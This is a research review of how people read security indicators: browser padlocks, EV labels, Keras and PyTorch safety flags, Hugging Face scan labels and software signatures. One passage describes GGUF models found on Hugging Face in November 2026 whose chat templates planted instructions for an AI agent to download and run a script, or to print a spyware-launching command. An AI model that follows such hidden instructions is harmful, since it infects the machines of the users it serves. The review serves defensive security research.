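Among respondents who mentioned the padlock icon, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Trust was high in both groups, perhaps because the shop looked professional. Most respondents judged the shop by its appearance, structure or content.

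The researchers then showed respondents the panel that opens when a Chrome user clicks the icon. It displayed the accurate message "connection is secure". Among those who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share who would continue rose from 17% to 78% in the group with no icon, and from 21% to 78% in the group with a neutral icon. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues regard this reassurance as a good result, which it is for a legitimate shop. But the panel gave no information about whether the shop was honest, so people seem to have taken an accurate statement about the connection as an answer to their doubts about the seller. Part of the rise may be relief, since the missing padlock had alarmed them.

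The researchers warn that their numbers may not apply to real browsing. Outside a survey, people are less likely to think about the icon or make a conscious decision about trust, and shoppers who really want something may go ahead without a padlock. The survey also prompted respondents to think about safety with the words "you wonder if it is safe to order the plants", according to the slides that von Zezschwitz and colleagues presented. All three researchers worked for Google, which had announced in 2018 that it would eventually remove the padlock, though their finding that its absence put off many buyers did not support that plan.

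An older result is consistent with this. *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014), a study of security problems in translucent screen designs, included a short follow-up test. When researchers removed the padlock from a screenshot of a genuine page, the share of favourable answers fell from 71% to 48%.

### Other surveys and a phishing test

British web users also did badly when they had to say what the padlock meant without a list of answers, which can suggest ideas to people. Carroll (2023), in *Human-Browser Interaction*, surveyed 528 people aged 18 to 86, more than half of them with a degree. Of the 463 who answered the padlock question, 63% knew or thought they knew its meaning, but only 7% gave the correct one, as Carroll writes in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, an article republished by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Some thought it meant that the site was "genuine",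 or that it contained no viruses or suspicious links.

Carroll's results depend on how strictly one marks the answers. According to her paper's abstract, 69% "do not fully understand" the padlock, which would leave 31% who do, far more than 7%. By either standard, many people were overconfident.

This confidence can lead users to skip a more useful check. *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024) describes a test in which adults of different ages judged websites as they would on a smartphone. They mainly checked the security indicators and the look of the page, and none of them identified the fake site. One participant looked for HTTPS but did not usually examine the address, where a fake bank site is most likely to differ from the real one.

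Ma and colleagues tested whether HTTPS makes people easier to deceive. In March 2018 they emailed 266 staff in a university's IT organisation a fake warning that somebody might have broken into their device, and asked them to log in. The link led to a copy of the university's login page on a domain the university did not own. The researchers randomly chose whether the link and page used HTTPS or unencrypted HTTP. They discarded data from people who seemed to be playing with the page, which left 247 emails.

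Among the staff who opened the email, 72% of those with an HTTPS link visited the page, compared with 60% of those with an HTTP link. On the HTTPS page, 32 of 47 visitors (68%) entered a username and password, compared with 25 of 45 (56%) on the HTTP page. The paper's abstract gives the HTTPS figure as 58%, which doesn't match the counts. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.17 and p = 0.31), so gaps this large could easily arise by chance.

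The researchers could tell that someone had opened an email only if a tracking image loaded, and they detected more openings in the HTTP group. As a share of all emails sent, the difference in clicks looks even weaker, with 37% of HTTP recipients and 38% of HTTPS recipients visiting the page. The experiment is compatible with HTTPS making a phishing page more convincing, but also with no effect. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite the higher numbers for HTTPS without mentioning that the difference wasn't significant.

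### Why Chrome replaced the padlock

Chrome replaced the padlock in its address bar with the tune icon in September 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (May 2023), by Chrome's security team, had explained that many users took the padlock as a sign that a site was trustworthy, and that a 2016 redesign had not fixed this. The team cited the 11% figure and called the misunderstanding "not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites also use HTTPS.

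The padlock had also become too common to give visitors much help in telling one site from another. According to the Chromium Blog, only 14% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS in 2013. By 2023, Chrome on Windows loaded more than 95% of pages over HTTPS, so the padlock appeared on almost every page.

Chrome's team chose the tune icon because it does not imply "trustworthy", looks more clickable and reminds people of settings. The padlock still appears in the panel that the icon opens, beside the information about the connection. On iPhones, where users could not tap the padlock, Chrome planned to remove it without a replacement. Chrome still marks unencrypted pages as "not secure", which is a negative indicator, a warning that appears when a check fails or is missing.

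When Chrome tested a neutral icon on real users, they opened the panel more often than before. But in the 2022 survey, fewer people had clicked on the neutral icon (40%) than on the padlock (50%).

The padlock was the last of several security marks that Chrome removed. *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (Chromium Blog, 2018) announced that Chrome would remove its positive indicators step by step, starting with the word "Secure". Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* also lists the green colour and the "https://" before the address among the earlier removals. The 2018 announcement is itself loosely worded when it tells users to expect that the web is "safe by default", because an unmarked page may still be a phishing page.

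*A Study on Written Communication about Client-Side Web Security*, by Rauti, Laato and Farooq, examined the instructions that online banks and browser makers give their users and found that they often exaggerate the benefits of HTTPS. Some people may misread the padlock because they believed what their bank told them.

### Evidence that people ignore indicators

Although many people thought that the padlock made a site safe, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues found in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007) that bank customers did not hesitate to log in when it disappeared. They asked 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, to carry out routine tasks on its website. Some participants played a role with a test account, and others used their own accounts. The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. All 63 participants whose behaviour they could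 verify entered their passwords anyway, including 27 who were using their own accounts.

Then the researchers removed the picture that each customer had chosen for the bank to display on its login page. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, but 58 of 60 participants logged in anyway. Finally, the researchers showed a full-page browser warning, and 27 of 57 participants stopped, including 14 of the 22 who had their own money at stake.

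The warning seems to have worked much better than the missing indicators, but every participant encountered them in the same order, so suspicion may have built up by the end. Schechter and colleagues also note that customers who have learned to look for a picture may pay less attention to the padlock. People have also had nearly twenty years since the study to get used to browser warnings.

One participant in this experiment noticed a positive indicator and relied on it too much. He saw the right picture after the full-page warning, so he ignored the warning and entered his password. Several companies that used such pictures had encouraged customers to rely on them. ING Direct, for example, told customers that "you'll know immediately that it's safe to enter your Login PIN". But an attacker could fetch the picture from the real bank and display it on a fake page.

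#### Hiding the company's name from Chrome users

Thompson and colleagues, also at Google, ran a far larger experiment on extended validation (EV) certificates. To get one, a company pays extra and waits days or weeks while a certificate authority checks the legal entity behind the website. Browsers used to display the entity's name and country beside the address, so visitors to PayPal saw the company's name and "US".

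For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid this label from a random 1% of the users of its main version and kept it for another 1% as a control group. Each group contained millions of installations. Users without the label still saw a padlock.

Most behaviour stayed the same. For every 100 EV pages they loaded, users submitted 43.45 forms with the label and 43.49 without it. They accepted Chrome's suggestions for filling in card details 55.5% of the time with the label and 55.9% without. Time spent on the pages, downloads and how often users closed the tab did not change significantly either.

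The clearest change was that users without the label opened Chrome's information panel on 0.02% of page loads, compared with 0.25% for users with it. Users who saw the label may have clicked it out of curiosity, or by accident because it was large. One of the 20 most-visited EV sites also lost about a fifth of its visits per user, but this may reflect natural variation in browsing.

Hiding the label simulates an attack in which a fake site matches the real one except for the EV certificate. Thompson and colleagues note that people might react differently to a site with an obviously wrong address. The pages were also genuine, and many users presumably knew them already, so they had other reasons to continue.

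#### Fourteen designs

To see whether a clearer design would help, Thompson and colleagues tested 14 variations in surveys with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. None made a significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

Five variations tested the country code in the EV label. Respondents saw a PayPal or HSBC login page with the right code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% noticed anything odd in any version. One American who noticed "MX" on the PayPal page decided that "it seems legit". Two more variations compared an old and a new EV label from Apple's Safari browser. The other seven showed a Google login page at a tinyurl.com address and drew attention to the domain in different ways. Across these seven, 85% of respondents identified the site as Google's, and only 13% named the real domain.

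In the survey about country codes, between 16% and 35% of those who explained their answers mentioned the padlock or another sign of HTTPS as a reason to feel comfortable, while at most 2% mentioned the EV label.

Those who did notice the label could also have read too much into it. The CA/Browser Forum promises "trustworthy confirmation of the identity of the entity that controls the Web site" in its rules for EV certificates, *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026). "Trustworthy" describes the confirmation, and the entity may still be a fraud. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, states on its wiki that EV "does not mean 'secure' or 'safe'" and does not assure anyone that the certificate's holder behaves well.

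Two researchers each demonstrated the problem by obtaining an EV certificate. One was for a company called "Identity Verified", and the other was for "Stripe, Inc", a company with the same name as the well-known payments firm but registered in a different state. Each certificate correctly named a real legal entity. An honest site's certificate could also be confusing. Mint, a personal finance website, had one in the name of Intuit Inc., which many of its users would not have recognised.

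### Ignoring and over-reading

Separating people who ignore an indicator from people who over-read it makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile. Some users ignore the padlock and judge a shop on other grounds, such as its appearance, while others see the padlock and conclude that the shop is honest. An average over all users can hide the second group if it is small.

If a share *n* of users notices an indicator, and removing it makes them *d* percentage points less likely to go ahead, the average falls by *n* × *d* percentage points. If 1% of Chrome's users had noticed the missing EV label and submitted 25 fewer forms per 100 page loads, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.25 forms per 100 page loads. Thompson and colleagues could not have detected this drop, because the 95% confidence interval for their result runs from −0.30 to +0.37. If 5% of users had reacted as strongly,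 the rate would have fallen by 1.25, which they would almost certainly have detected. The experiment therefore rules out a strong reaction among many users, but not among a few.

People are much more likely to notice the padlock in a survey than in ordinary browsing. Half of the respondents who saw the padlock in the 2022 survey clicked on it when the researchers asked where they would look for more information. In Chrome's experiment, only 4.65% of users in the control group opened the panel behind the padlock at least once in two weeks. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people notice the padlock, though it is a better guide to what they conclude when they think about it.

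Familiarity probably explains some of the difference too. The bank's customers in 2007 knew the site they were using, and many of the American respondents felt comfortable about the PayPal page because they knew PayPal. The respondents in the 2022 survey had never seen the plant shop, so they had less to judge it by and more reason to look at the address bar.

It is well established that people misunderstand the padlock and that many don't react when an indicator is missing. The link between noticing an indicator and trusting a site too much is less certain. The evidence for it is mainly what people wrote in one survey, and the phishing experiment was too small to confirm it.

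Making the padlock larger would help people who overlook it but mislead more of those who read too much into it. Ruoti and colleagues, cited by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, concluded from earlier interviews that drawing attention to the padlock might even put users at risk. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people when something is suspicious, rather than marks that people have to notice and interpret. Chrome's combination of a neutral icon and a "not secure" warning partly fits this recommendation.

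### What carries over to model signatures

The kind of mistake people made in these studies probably carries over to signed models, although none of the researchers showed participants one. Many respondents inferred that a website was secure because its connection was, and a developer could similarly infer that a model is safe because its files are unchanged. The word "signed" may be less misleading than a picture of a lock, but "verified" and "trusted", which vendors often use beside it, are probably not.

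A developer choosing between two models is also more like the visitor to the plant shop than like someone logging in to a familiar bank. She doesn't know either model, she is comparing them on purpose, and she may well be thinking about safety. That makes her more likely than an ordinary web user to notice a badge, so the greater danger is that she will read too much into it. This doesn't apply to a colleague whose program downloads a model by name, because he never sees the page.

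Signature badges are much rarer than padlocks. By 2022 web users expected a padlock, and its absence put many of them off. As long as most models have no badge, a missing one will alarm few developers. But a rare badge may stand out more, and even a slight preference can decide which of two similar models a developer chooses.

The EV studies also weaken the case for a badge that names the signer. Hardly anyone used the company name in the EV label, although a careful reader could use a signer's name to catch an impostor. A lookalike account on a model hub could exploit the same inattention as the second "Stripe, Inc".

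If a company's servers refuse to load a model without a valid signature from an expected signer, it doesn't matter whether employees notice a badge. This is stricter than the browser warning of 2007, which about half of the participants clicked past. But people can still read too much into an automatic check. For example, an engineer who hears that the servers load only verified models may assume that the check also keeps out harmful ones.

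People who work with models know more about computers than the average shopper, but that may protect them less than one would hope. In the 2018 phishing test, 57 of the 92 IT staff who reached the fake page entered a username and password, though the email was urgent and arrived after working hours, which may have made them less careful. According to Thompson and colleagues, a 2019 study by Krombholz and colleagues found many misconceptions about HTTPS among system administrators as well as ordinary users.

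## How machine-learning practitioners read "safe" labels

A developer who downloads a model may see the word "safe" on the download page and again in the code that opens the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed machine-learning practitioners about such labels and tested how much protection the labelled software gave.

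### Comfort with safe_mode and weights_only

The survey dealt with claim 5 on the ladder, that loading a model runs no malicious code. Keras and PyTorch, two widely used libraries for building and running models, each have a setting that restricts what a file can do while it loads. Some Keras models contain Python code, which Keras is meant to refuse when `safe_mode` is on, as it is by default. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting loads only the model's numbers, so the user must get the code that defines the model's structure from somewhere else, and that code could be malicious too.

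Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano recruited survey participants through social media and by contacting professionals directly. They did not reveal that the study was about security, because they wanted to see what concerns people had without a hint. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Among them, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity, and 11 in related fields such as data science. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning at 3.47 out of 5.

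Respondents rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running each of four short scripts that loaded a shared model. Two scripts used Keras, one with `safe_mode` on and one with it off, and two used PyTorch, one with `weights_only` on and one with it off. Respondents who felt uncomfortable could choose reasons from a list, which included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks, or write their own.

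| | Keras, `safe_mode` off | Keras, `safe_mode` on | PyTorch, `weights_only` off | PyTorch, `weights_only` on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average comfort (out of 10) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried that the file might run code of an attacker's choice | 44 (83%) | 8 (15.1%) | 28 (52.8%) | 13 (24.5%) |

Most respondents seem to have thought that `safe_mode` removed the danger altogether. It does block one way of hiding code in a model, so it is reasonable to feel somewhat more comfortable with it on. Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about code, compared with only four of the other 44 respondents. Most of those 44 had expertise in machine learning, which evidently helped little, and even among the specialists, five of the nine did not mention the risk.

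The name of the Keras flag may have contributed. With either flag off, a model file can run any code, but many more respondents worried about this with Keras than with PyTorch. `safe_mode=False` reads almost like a warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical preference. With the flags on, comfort rose by 3.3 points for Keras and 1.1 for PyTorch. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names may explain part of the difference, but also that respondents may have been uneasy about having to supply PyTorch's missing code themselves. A cleaner test would show people the same Keras script with a neutral name for the flag.

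The same people rated both scripts in each pair, so the researchers compared each person's two ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the changes by size, then adds up the ranks of the increases and the decreases separately. If three people's ratings changed by +4, +3 and −1, the increases would have ranks 3 and 2, totalling 5, and the decrease would have rank 1. If the flag made no difference, the two sums should be about equal over many people. Sums as unequal as those observed would be very unlikely by chance for Keras (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹) and unlikely for PyTorch (p = 0.005). The effect size, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch.

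These figures show that the flags affected respondents, but not how practitioners in general would react, because the sample is small and self-selected. Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than representative. People who see two nearly identical scripts are also likely to look for the difference, so the survey probably exaggerates how much attention a flag gets in ordinary work. Since `safe_mode` is on by default, many Keras users never need to type it.

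The researchers also asked whether respondents' comfort would change if they loaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face, which scans files for malicious code. Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) said it would increase. The question didn't separate Hugging Face's scanning from its reputation, so some of them may have been thinking of its reputation instead.

### Six vulnerabilities

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. Each one allowed a model file to run an attacker's code on a user's computer when the user opened the file with the affected library. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022. Its documentation promises "secure persistence" but also warns that the library is still in development and may have unresolved security problems.

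Both libraries store a model mainly as a structured description, which the loading program has to turn back into working code. The user's protection therefore depends on how carefully that program checks what it is building, even though storing a description sounds safer than storing code.

The first Keras vulnerability let a file run code even though `safe_mode` was on. Keras's developers responded in version 3.9 by restricting which components a model could use. The researchers then found a way round that restriction, and the developers tightened the checks again. In the third case, Keras ignored `safe_mode` without warning when opening files in an older format, so users who had switched it on had no reason to suspect that it was doing nothing.

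Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, declined to fix this third problem. It told the researchers that it no longer considered the flag reliable enough to be a security boundary, and wrote: "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The team added that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who then fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

In Skops, users are supposed to review a list of unfamiliar components before they load a model. Because of two vulnerabilities, the list could look harmless even though the file would run something else. Because of a third, Skops opened some files with an older, less secure method without telling the user. Its developers fixed all three in versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0.

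The survey's respondents understandably did not know about these flaws. Before this research, the public register of vulnerabilities had no entry for `safe_mode` and only one for Skops. According to Keras's documentation, loading a model could trigger arbitrary code when `safe_mode` was off, so respondents could reasonably trust that turning it on prevented this.

Fixes also help only the people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads after the release of Keras 3.9 and found that versions from 2023 were still more popular than most newer ones. They don't treat this as rigorous proof, but it suggests that many people were still running software in which "safe" meant less than in the latest version.

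### "Safe" in a format no scanner supported

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether a scanner on the model hub would catch a malicious file before a vulnerable library opened it. Several weeks after details of the six vulnerabilities became public, they uploaded files that exploited them, with Hugging Face's permission. They added five Keras models for comparison, one malicious and four harmless. Two of the harmless models contained code that did nothing.

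Four scanners examined each upload, and Hugging Face displayed the most severe of their results as the final label.

| Files uploaded | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | No final label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four malicious Keras models | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Three malicious files for Skops | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two harmless Keras models containing code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two harmless Keras models without code | 0 | 2 | 0 |

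The unlabelled Keras model got stuck in one scanner's queue, and uploading it again didn't help. The malicious Skops file that the scanners caught was in a common format they could read.

The other two were in Skops's own format, which none of the four scanners supported. Two scanners reported "No issue", one reported "not a pickle" (pickle is a Python file format that can carry code) and one reported "not a model". Hugging Face combined these results into a "Safe" label, which showed only that no scanner had raised an alarm. Visitors could not distinguish this label from one based on a thorough check. This is especially awkward because Hugging Face itself promotes Skops as a secure way to share models.

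Half of the "Safe" labels in this test were on malicious files, but that doesn't measure the error rate on the hub, because the researchers built most of their files to be malicious. Most uploaded models are presumably harmless, so most "Safe" labels on the hub are presumably right. Users therefore have little chance to learn from experience how weak the label is, because most labels would also be right if Hugging Face marked every file "Safe" without scanning it.

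The scanners also raised false alarms, and both harmless models containing code were labelled "Unsafe". Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore warnings, and they make it hard to count malicious models. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. Some of those models were probably harmless, because Protect AI's scanner was among those that flagged the do-nothing code.

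### The malicious models of November 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face called its file badges "ok" and "infected" on its malware scanning page, but still used "safe" for a repository with no flagged files. JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face uses, warns in its guide *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face may mark a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's own product finds nothing malicious, and vice versa.

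The scanners have improved for some formats. Cisco has extended ClamAV, the general antivirus program among the four, to detect certain risks in two common types of model file. JFrog lists GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, among the formats it scans for malicious code, but it still does not list Skops.

A discovery in November 2026 shows how much a scan can miss. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a search, done for the security project Malspark, of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The search found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total, but this is not a count of victims, because one person can download a file several times and never run it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

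In all five models, the malicious instructions came from the chat template, a small program stored with a model that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. In three, the template could insert an instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two, from an account called Mir2k, had Windows spyware attached to the model file. Their template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the spyware if the user ran it.

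ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about the files while they were online. In the 2025 tests, files without an alert were labeled "Safe", but it is unclear whether these five were. The site's antivirus program may not even have scanned them all. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, an article on a German AI site, Cornelißen (2026) cites Hugging Face's documentation as limiting scans to files under 2 GB. The July version of the documentation mentioned no such limit. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which normally take up more than 2 GB even when quantized.

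Loading any of the five models did no harm. Harm occurred only if a user ran the command that the model printed, or if an agent with permission to run commands followed the hidden instruction. Claim 5 was true of these files in that narrow sense, but claim 6, that the model behaves as intended, was false. A scanner that looked only for code that runs on loading could have passed all five and been right about what it checked. But someone who saw "Safe" beside one of these models would hardly have taken the label to cover only that check.

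Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who inspected only the templates before then would have found nothing wrong, though the spying program was already in the file. A label applies only to the version that was scanned, and its accuracy depends on how well the scanners could read that version at the time.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen found a copy of one model still available from Ollama, another model download service, where users had downloaded it 173 times. The file's SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, which confirmed that Ollama was distributing it, although users usually take a matching hash as reassurance that they have the file they wanted. Cornelißen advises teams to record the hashes of models they have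 checked.

### What practitioners report about verifying signatures

The evidence so far concerns flags and scan labels, so it applies to signature badges only by analogy. "Signed" implies less than "safe" and is closer to `weights_only`, which describes what the software does and leaves users to judge how useful that is. `weights_only` raised comfort by about a third as much as `safe_mode` did, which is mildly encouraging for a badge labelled "Signed", but less so for one labelled "Verified" or "Trusted". Even so, `weights_only` halved the number of people who worried about malicious code.

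Two studies from Purdue University examine signing itself, though they focus on the tools rather than on badges. For the first, *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 experienced security practitioners at 13 companies, most of which used Sigstore. They found their first participants through a colleague's contacts among the organisers of a software conference, and others by recommendation, so the group probably leaned towards people who already believed in signing.

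Eight participants praised Sigstore for being easy to use. One said that signing took a single command and verifying took one more. Another liked being able to say "this is signed with [Jane]'s public GitHub identity", which accurately describes what a signature establishes. However, these participants ran or oversaw signing for their organisations, so they are the least likely to confuse a signature with a safety check. The interviews don't show what their colleagues think when a dashboard marks a file as verified.

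The participants had more trouble with the work around those two commands. Six found the documentation inadequate in some way, and three had difficulty using Sigstore's public log on networks without an internet connection, where companies often keep their most sensitive systems. One complained about the effort of monitoring the log, though misuse of a stolen account can go unnoticed if nobody does. Kalu and colleagues surveyed the Sigstore community to find out how common these problems were, but after five months they had only seven usable responses.

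In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub discussions started by users and developers of five groups of signing tools between November 2021 and November 2025. The researchers classified 180 of them by hand and had a language model classify the rest by the same rules. On a separate set of 80 that people had also classified, the model almost always agreed with them about whether a discussion concerned usability, but less often about the exact type of problem.

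They counted 2,965 discussions (76%) as relevant to usability, but nearly half of these were about HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing passwords and keys that does much more than signing. People also tend to open a discussion when something has gone wrong, so the percentage doesn't measure how often signing goes wrong.

Individual complaints are more informative for anyone who relies on verification. One was that a guide to Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, left out the options that specify the expected signer and login provider. The whole check depends on those options. Another was that a tool called Notation rejected a signature without showing which of the user's rules it had broken. The user had to turn on detailed diagnostic messages to discover that the name in the certificate didn't match. Kalu and colleagues point out that with vague errors like this, users may struggle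 to tell a real verification failure from a mistake in their own settings. After several false alarms, a user may be tempted to turn the check off.

Usability complaints about Cosign fell by almost 4% a month over the four years. The tool may have become easier to use, or people may have stopped reporting problems they had gotten used to. In either case, the decline doesn't show whether users understand what a successful result means. Someone who takes "verified" to mean "harmless" sees the command succeed and has no reason to complain, so the misunderstanding doesn't appear in an issue tracker.

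## How much a valid signature says about the risk of harm

A developer who takes "verified" to mean "harmless" has misunderstood the signature, but she could still be right to prefer the signed model. If people who publish malicious models hardly ever sign them, a signed model is less likely to be malicious, even though nobody examined the files. The signature is no evidence of lower risk if those people sign as often as everybody else.

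### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a model hub has M malicious models and B benign ones, and that a share *a* of the malicious models and a share *b* of the benign ones carry a valid signature. The signed models then include *a*M malicious and *b*B benign ones, so the odds of malice among them are (M/B) × (*a*/*b*). This is Bayes' rule, usually written as:

odds of malice after seeing a signature = prior odds × P(signed | malicious) / P(signed | benign)

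The prior odds are the odds that a model is malicious before anyone checks for a signature. P(signed | malicious) is the share of malicious models that are signed, and P(signed | benign) is the share of benign models that are. Finding a signature changes the odds only if these shares differ. It lowers the odds that the model is malicious if the ratio of the first share to the second is below 1, and raises them if the ratio is above 1.

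The table works this out using hypothetical figures for a hub with a million models. Of these, 1,000 are malicious, so the prior risk is 1 in 1,000 (0.1%).

| Hypothetical case | Malicious models with a signature | Benign models with a signature | Ratio | Risk if signed | Risk if unsigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers rarely sign | 2% (20) | 20% (199,800) | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
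| Nearly everybody signs | 95% (950) | 95% (949,050) | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attackers sign more than others | 40% (400) | 20% (199,800) | 2 | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The signatures are valid in all three cases, and the program that checks them gives the same result. Choosing a signed model cuts the developer's risk to a tenth in the first case and doubles it in the third.

A hub that signs every upload automatically, as Kaggle's prototype did, produces the second case by design.

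The same formula applies to unintended harm. The publisher of a model that invents refund policies has no reason to leave it unsigned, so the ratio for that fault is probably close to 1, or a little lower if careful publishers sign more often.

There seem to be no published figures for the shares of malicious and of benign models that are signed, so it is unclear which case is closest to a real hub. Figures for older marks suggest that the first case doesn't last when a mark is easy to get.

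### How phishing sites adopted HTTPS

If people trust signed models and signing costs almost nothing, attackers will sign theirs. As more attackers do this, the ratio of the signing rate among harmful models to the rate among harmless ones rises towards 1. It can even exceed 1, because well-known publishers can manage without a signature, while unknown attackers need something to make them look respectable.

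Phishing sites went through most of this process in about four years. The security company PhishLabs counts how many phishing sites use HTTPS, which gave them a padlock in the browser, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes the counts. The first two figures below come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018), and the others from its reports for the 3rd quarter of 2018, the 4th quarter of 2019 and the 3rd quarter of 2020.

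| Quarter | Share of phishing sites using HTTPS |
| --- | --- |
| 3rd quarter of 2016 | Under 3% |
| 3rd quarter of 2017 | Almost 25% |
| 3rd quarter of 2018 | 50% |
| 4th quarter of 2019 | Almost 75% |
| 3rd quarter of 2020 | 80% |

Honest sites were adopting HTTPS too, so the ratio of the phishing rate to the honest rate matters more than the rise among phishing sites. Around 2017, Chrome desktop users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS, which suggests a ratio below 0.5. In 2020, APWG compared the 80% for phishing sites with a survey in which 66.8% of all websites used HTTPS by default. Taken at face value, these figures give a ratio of 1.2, which means the padlock had become weak evidence of phishing. Both comparisons are rough, since the first mixes pages with sites and the second combines two surveys, but the ratio clearly rose.

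Some of the rise took no effort by the phishers, because a phishing page on a hacked website uses that site's certificate. But when PhishLabs looked at HTTPS phishing against two of the most imitated brands in 2017, nearly three-quarters of the sites were on domains the phishers had registered themselves. APWG cites onlinecheckdevice.live, which a phisher bought on 31 January 2018 and immediately used for a copy of PayPal's site. The certificate came from Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically and for free.

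The latest figure is higher still. *Phishing falls as attackers turn to AI & encryption* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 95.2% of the phishing attempts the security company Zscaler saw in 2025 arrived through encrypted traffic. Zscaler counts attempts rather than sites, so its figure isn't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Nearly all ordinary pages now use HTTPS too, so the web today looks almost exactly like the second hypothetical case.

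The details of a certificate, such as its issuer, can be informative even when having a certificate is not. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of website scans, Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates in 68.0% of phishing scans, excluding sites on free hosting, and in 38.3% of benign ones. That ratio of about 1.8 is of some use to an automatic filter, but it gives a visitor little reason to avoid a site.

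Far fewer phishers used more expensive certificates. PhishLabs examined 53,189 certificates from phishing sites in 2020, and only 0.1% were extended validation (EV) certificates. If more than 0.1% of honest sites' certificates were EV, having one made a site more likely to be honest. Unfortunately, almost none of Chrome's users noticed the EV mark.

### Signed malware on Windows

Windows programs are a closer comparison because publishers sign the program itself, as they would a model. Code-signing certificates cost money, and the issuing authority is supposed to check who is applying, so one would expect malware to be signed less often than ordinary software.

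Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, in *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, found the opposite. They studied about 3 million downloads on 1.1 million computers over seven months of 2014, using data from the security company Trend Micro. They sorted the files into malicious and benign using lists of known software and the results of many antivirus programs, and checked again almost two years later to give the antivirus companies time to catch up. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* gives the share of each type that carried a signature. The last column is that share divided by the share for benign files.

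| Type of file | Signed | Ratio to benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 30.7% | 1 |
| All malicious | 66% | 2.1 |
| Droppers (programs that install other malware) | 85.6% | 2.8 |
| Potentially unwanted programs | 76.0% | 2.5 |
| Ransomware | 44.4% | 1.4 |
| Banking malware | 1.2% | 0.04 |

Overall, these files match the third hypothetical case. But the signed files were much less likely than the unsigned ones to be banking malware, and much more likely to be droppers. Trend Micro suggests that criminals used their expensive certificates on the programs that had to run first and get past the computer's defences. Malware that arrives later, on a computer they already control, needs a signature less.

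The ratio of 2.1 is probably too high for software in general. Rahbarinia and colleagues recorded at most the first 20 downloads of each file and left out downloads from major companies such as Microsoft, whose updates presumably carry signatures. They also couldn't classify 83% of the files. A user choosing among obscure downloads in 2014 had good reason not to be reassured by a signature, but that reasoning doesn't apply to someone installing Microsoft's updates.

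Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, found a very different share. Only about 1 in 67 of the 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged carried any signature. They counted every flagged file, whereas the 2014 study covered programs that people had downloaded from the web and run. The difference suggests the ratio depends heavily on how a file reaches its user, so a figure from one model hub might not hold on another.

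To find out how malicious files came to be signed, Kim and colleagues removed adware and similar programs, then looked for files that at least 20 antivirus programs considered malicious. This left 325 files with signatures, 189 of them properly signed, using 111 different certificates.

| How the attackers probably got the certificate | Certificates |
| --- | --- |
| They stole a real publisher's private key | 72 |
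| They applied in the name of a real company or person | 22 |
| They applied through a shell company | 5 |
| They infected a developer's computer, so that the developer signed the malware unknowingly | 3 |
| Unclear | 9 |

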